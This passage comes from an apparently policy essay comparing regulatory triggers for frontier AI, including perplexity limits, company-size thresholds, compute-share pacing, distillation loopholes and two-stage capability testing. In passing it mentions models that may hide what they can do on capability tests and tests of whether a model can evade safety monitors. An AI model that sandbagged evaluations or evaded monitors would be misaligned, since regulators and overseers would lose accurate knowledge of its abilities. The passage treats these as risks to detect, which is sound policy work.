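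The third objection is that a limit on pre-training alone would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post. The incentive is plausible because OpenAI shifted effort to post-training without any limit in place, after finding that it offered better returns.

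These objections are convincing against a limit on perplexity alone, but weaker against Pachocki's proposal, which was for common limits based on loss "and other measurements". Kaplan's alternative also combines loss, a capability score (such as the ECI) taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors placed inside the companies would check the figures for models that outsiders can't access.

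### Whether perplexity registers token efficiency

In the earlier examples, a developer taught a 100-billion-parameter model to answer in 5,000 tokens instead of 20,000. OpenAI measures perplexity on the base model, before this training, so the figure would not change. Measuring the finished model wouldn't help much, because during the measurement it only assigns probabilities to existing text and writes no reasoning. Extra inference at deployment leaves perplexity unchanged for the same reason.

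Perplexity captures one source of token efficiency, a stronger base model, because stronger base models have lower loss. A falling loss can therefore be an early sign that reasoning will get shorter, but it doesn't show how much shorter.

Measuring loss should capture only some of the gains from distillation. If a student model learns to match its teacher's probabilities throughout pre-training, it should predict text better than it otherwise would, and its loss should be lower. But if the student is only fine-tuned on written solutions, it gains its new skills after the loss is measured.

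Perplexity has a clear advantage over a FLOP count because it measures what pre-training achieved. If a better method reaches a loss of 0.88 with a tenth of the compute, the model still crosses a limit of 0.88. Mowshowitz quotes Tenobrus, a METR employee speaking personally, who thinks perplexity is much better than compute alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. METR can't separate the effects of efficiency and larger runs in OpenAI's loss data, but a limit on loss would apply in either case.

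Perplexity may also be useful for checking other tests. Kaplan says that loss tends to indicate the least a model can do, but not the most. If a model with very low loss does badly on a capability test, the testers may have given it too few tokens, or the model may be hiding what it can do. A regulator could retest the model when it sees that mismatch. Laboratories can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, months before they can test the finished model.

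### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a frontier AI law apply to large developers, identified by something like annual spending on AI research and development or on compute, rather than by the properties of their models. In July 2025, they expected such a law to cover five to ten companies in the United States. Those companies' duties could still include testing particular models, but the tests wouldn't determine which companies the law covers.

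Their main example is o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at programming and mathematics but almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in the same subjects. California nevertheless adopted the 10^26 threshold in September 2025. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models later showed a similar gap on a larger scale.

They also list questions that a compute rule would have to address. If a model keeps learning after release, does all the compute used to run it count as training? If a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, should the law cover a successor that the developer trains below the threshold using that design? The second question looked speculative in 2025 but is more pressing now that Anthropic expects AI to do more of the research that makes training more efficient. Different states could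 answer these questions differently, so the same model could be a frontier model in one state and not in another.

A company-wide rule avoids these problems if the duties apply to everything the company does. The safety framework would then cover a large developer's flagship, its smaller models and any private teacher model. It could also cover risks that aren't tied to any one model, such as the handling of secret algorithms and employees sabotaging safety systems, both of which Ball and Ramakrishnan mention.

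The choice of measure affects how well a company-size trigger withstands efficiency gains. Revenue is easy to check, and California already adds up the revenue of affiliated companies, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting into smaller companies. But a revenue threshold can miss a well-funded laboratory that builds a powerful model before it sells anything. A threshold based on research spending would cover that laboratory. It would require rules on what counts as research, but accountants have long dealt with that question in tax law.

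Total compute is the measure that token efficiency affects most. If a company uses 51% of its chips to serve customers, and its models start answering with a quarter of the tokens, it needs 38% less compute overall to do the same work. A company somewhat above a threshold on total compute could drop below it. But it would probably use the freed chips for something else. A threshold based only on research spending would also avoid most of the problem.

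Congress is considering a bill that also uses company size, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July 2026. It would set national rules on independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with requirements that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte says the bill concentrates on "the largest developers and most advanced models", so it appears to need a way to identify advanced models too. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor.

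### The share of compute spent on capabilities research

Another way to regulate companies is to look at how they divide their compute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to verify that a company has moved chips away from making its models more capable. Both also write for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group. Their method has four steps:

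1. The company logs every job on its chips in GPU-hours (the use of one AI chip for an hour), with details such as the user, the model and the data.
2. It converts the different chips to a common unit, and sorts the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't.
3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group.
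4. An outside auditor checks the result.

In their example, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's compute without pacing and 20% with it, while the share for serving customers rises to 51%. They count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety, but admit that the boundary is hard to define. They also admit that their basic method wouldn't work against a company determined to cheat, which could rent chips elsewhere or mislabel its research. With stronger auditing, they think the error could fall to about 6%.

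The aim is to slow the largest developers, but the share of compute a company uses for capabilities research would be a poor test of which companies to regulate. A start-up with ten employees and no customers may use nearly all its compute for this research, while a large company with a billion users may use a small fraction. A law would still need a size criterion to decide which companies have to report.

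A limit on the share also loosens as methods improve. Agents that do AI research write reasoning tokens too, so if they need a quarter as many, the same GPU-hours support about four times as much of their work. More efficient training has a similar effect, because 20% of a company's chips can then produce a better model.

In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest correcting for this by measuring frontier capabilities. Companies would have to use, for example, at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and outputs they publish. If both are shares of total compute, at most 5% would be left for everything else. The government would measure capabilities, perhaps with the ECI, and raise or lower the minimums as needed. If shorter reasoning or better algorithms made progress too fast, the measurements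 should show it.

They also describe a rule that would make a company wait about nine months after a model finished training before using it for AI research. Gains in token efficiency or training efficiency can't shorten that wait, and further training to shorten the model's reasoning would presumably restart it. The rule addresses only the danger of AI speeding up its own development, so it would do nothing about a model that helps outsiders with hacking.

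### Small companies with efficient models

A small company can fall below any size threshold. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, training a student model with 10^24 FLOP costs about $700,000. Anthropic's proposed threshold for research spending is $1 billion a year, more than a thousand times as much. Even a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about 7% of that, although salaries and failed experiments would add a great deal.

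Ball and Ramakrishnan have a partial answer. They are concerned with new risks at the frontier, where development costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and they don't want company size to be the only basis for AI law. Through duties on large developers, the government would still learn of a new danger before small companies reach it. This is a good defense of size-based duties for the relative job, but a weaker one for the absolute job, because the warning places no duty on a small company that later reaches the same danger.

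Anthropic's framework covers only developers that meet both its compute and size criteria, so each criterion exempts some developers. A law that required only one of the two would also cover a small company with a very large model and a large company whose models all needed little compute. It still wouldn't cover the small company whose student model was trained with 10^24 FLOP. Only a capability trigger would cover that company, and only if someone tested its model.

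Small companies could also have lighter duties instead of none. A small developer might only have to run automated tests of a model's hacking ability and report any result above a set level, while large companies would also need audits and a full safety framework. Tests for biological risk would still be a problem, because a small company may lack the expertise to run them properly.

### Testing in two stages

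A two-stage law would follow Heim and Koessler's idea of using compute as a first filter, then use test results to decide any further duties. Europe's rebuttable presumption is similar, except that the duties apply from the start.

The weakness is that either stage can miss dangerous models. If the compute filter includes 90% of dangerous models and the tests identify 80% of those, the two stages together identify 72% of all dangerous models. Better tests can't recover the models that the filter missed. With a filter at 10^25 FLOP, the distilled student would never be tested, however dangerous it was.

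Having more than one trigger for testing would help. A law could require tests for any model above 10^25 FLOP, any general-purpose model from a large developer, and any model that a developer knowingly distilled from a covered one. The last condition would restore part of what New York deleted, but it would require only testing instead of a full set of obligations. A regulator could also order tests of other models after a credible warning, as the Commission can. For an open-weight model, the warning may come too late, since nobody can recall copies people have already downloaded.

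The second stage needs its own rules on who runs the tests and how often. A developer whose duties depend on the result has a reason to test the model only with a small token budget. American states differ on whether to require outside evaluators. According to CSIS, New York and California dropped such a requirement, Illinois imposed one, and a pending Michigan bill would do the same. Tests also need to be repeated, because an update can make a model more capable within the same token budget while adding almost nothing to its training compute. A law could require a new test whenever a developer releases an update that raises scores or substantially cuts token use.

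The table compares how well each trigger does the absolute job. The entries for capability tests assume that someone retests the model after a change and the model doesn't hide its ability. "More inference" means users let a finished model reason for longer or make more attempts.

| Trigger | Fewer reasoning tokens | More inference | Distillation | Cheaper training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Mostly withstands | Fails | Fails | Fails |
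| Inference compute per task | Fails | Withstands | Fails if the student is much smaller | Withstands unless the model also shrinks |
| Perplexity of the base model | Mostly withstands | Fails | Fails for written solutions | Withstands for pre-training only |
| Capability test with a small token budget | Withstands | Fails | Withstands | Withstands |
| Capability test with a large token budget | Withstands | Withstands | Withstands | Withstands |
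| Revenue or research spending | Withstands for large companies only | Withstands for large companies only | Withstands for large companies only | Withstands for large companies only |
| Share of compute spent on capabilities research | Weakens | Fails for customers' use | Fails for companies too small to report | Weakens |
| Compute filter, then a test with a large budget | Withstands above the filter | Withstands above the filter | Fails for small students | Withstands until dangerous models fall below the filter |
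| Several routes into testing, then a test with a large budget | Withstands for models that reach testing | Withstands for models that reach testing | Withstands if the developer or regulator identifies the student | Withstands for large companies, and for others after a warning |
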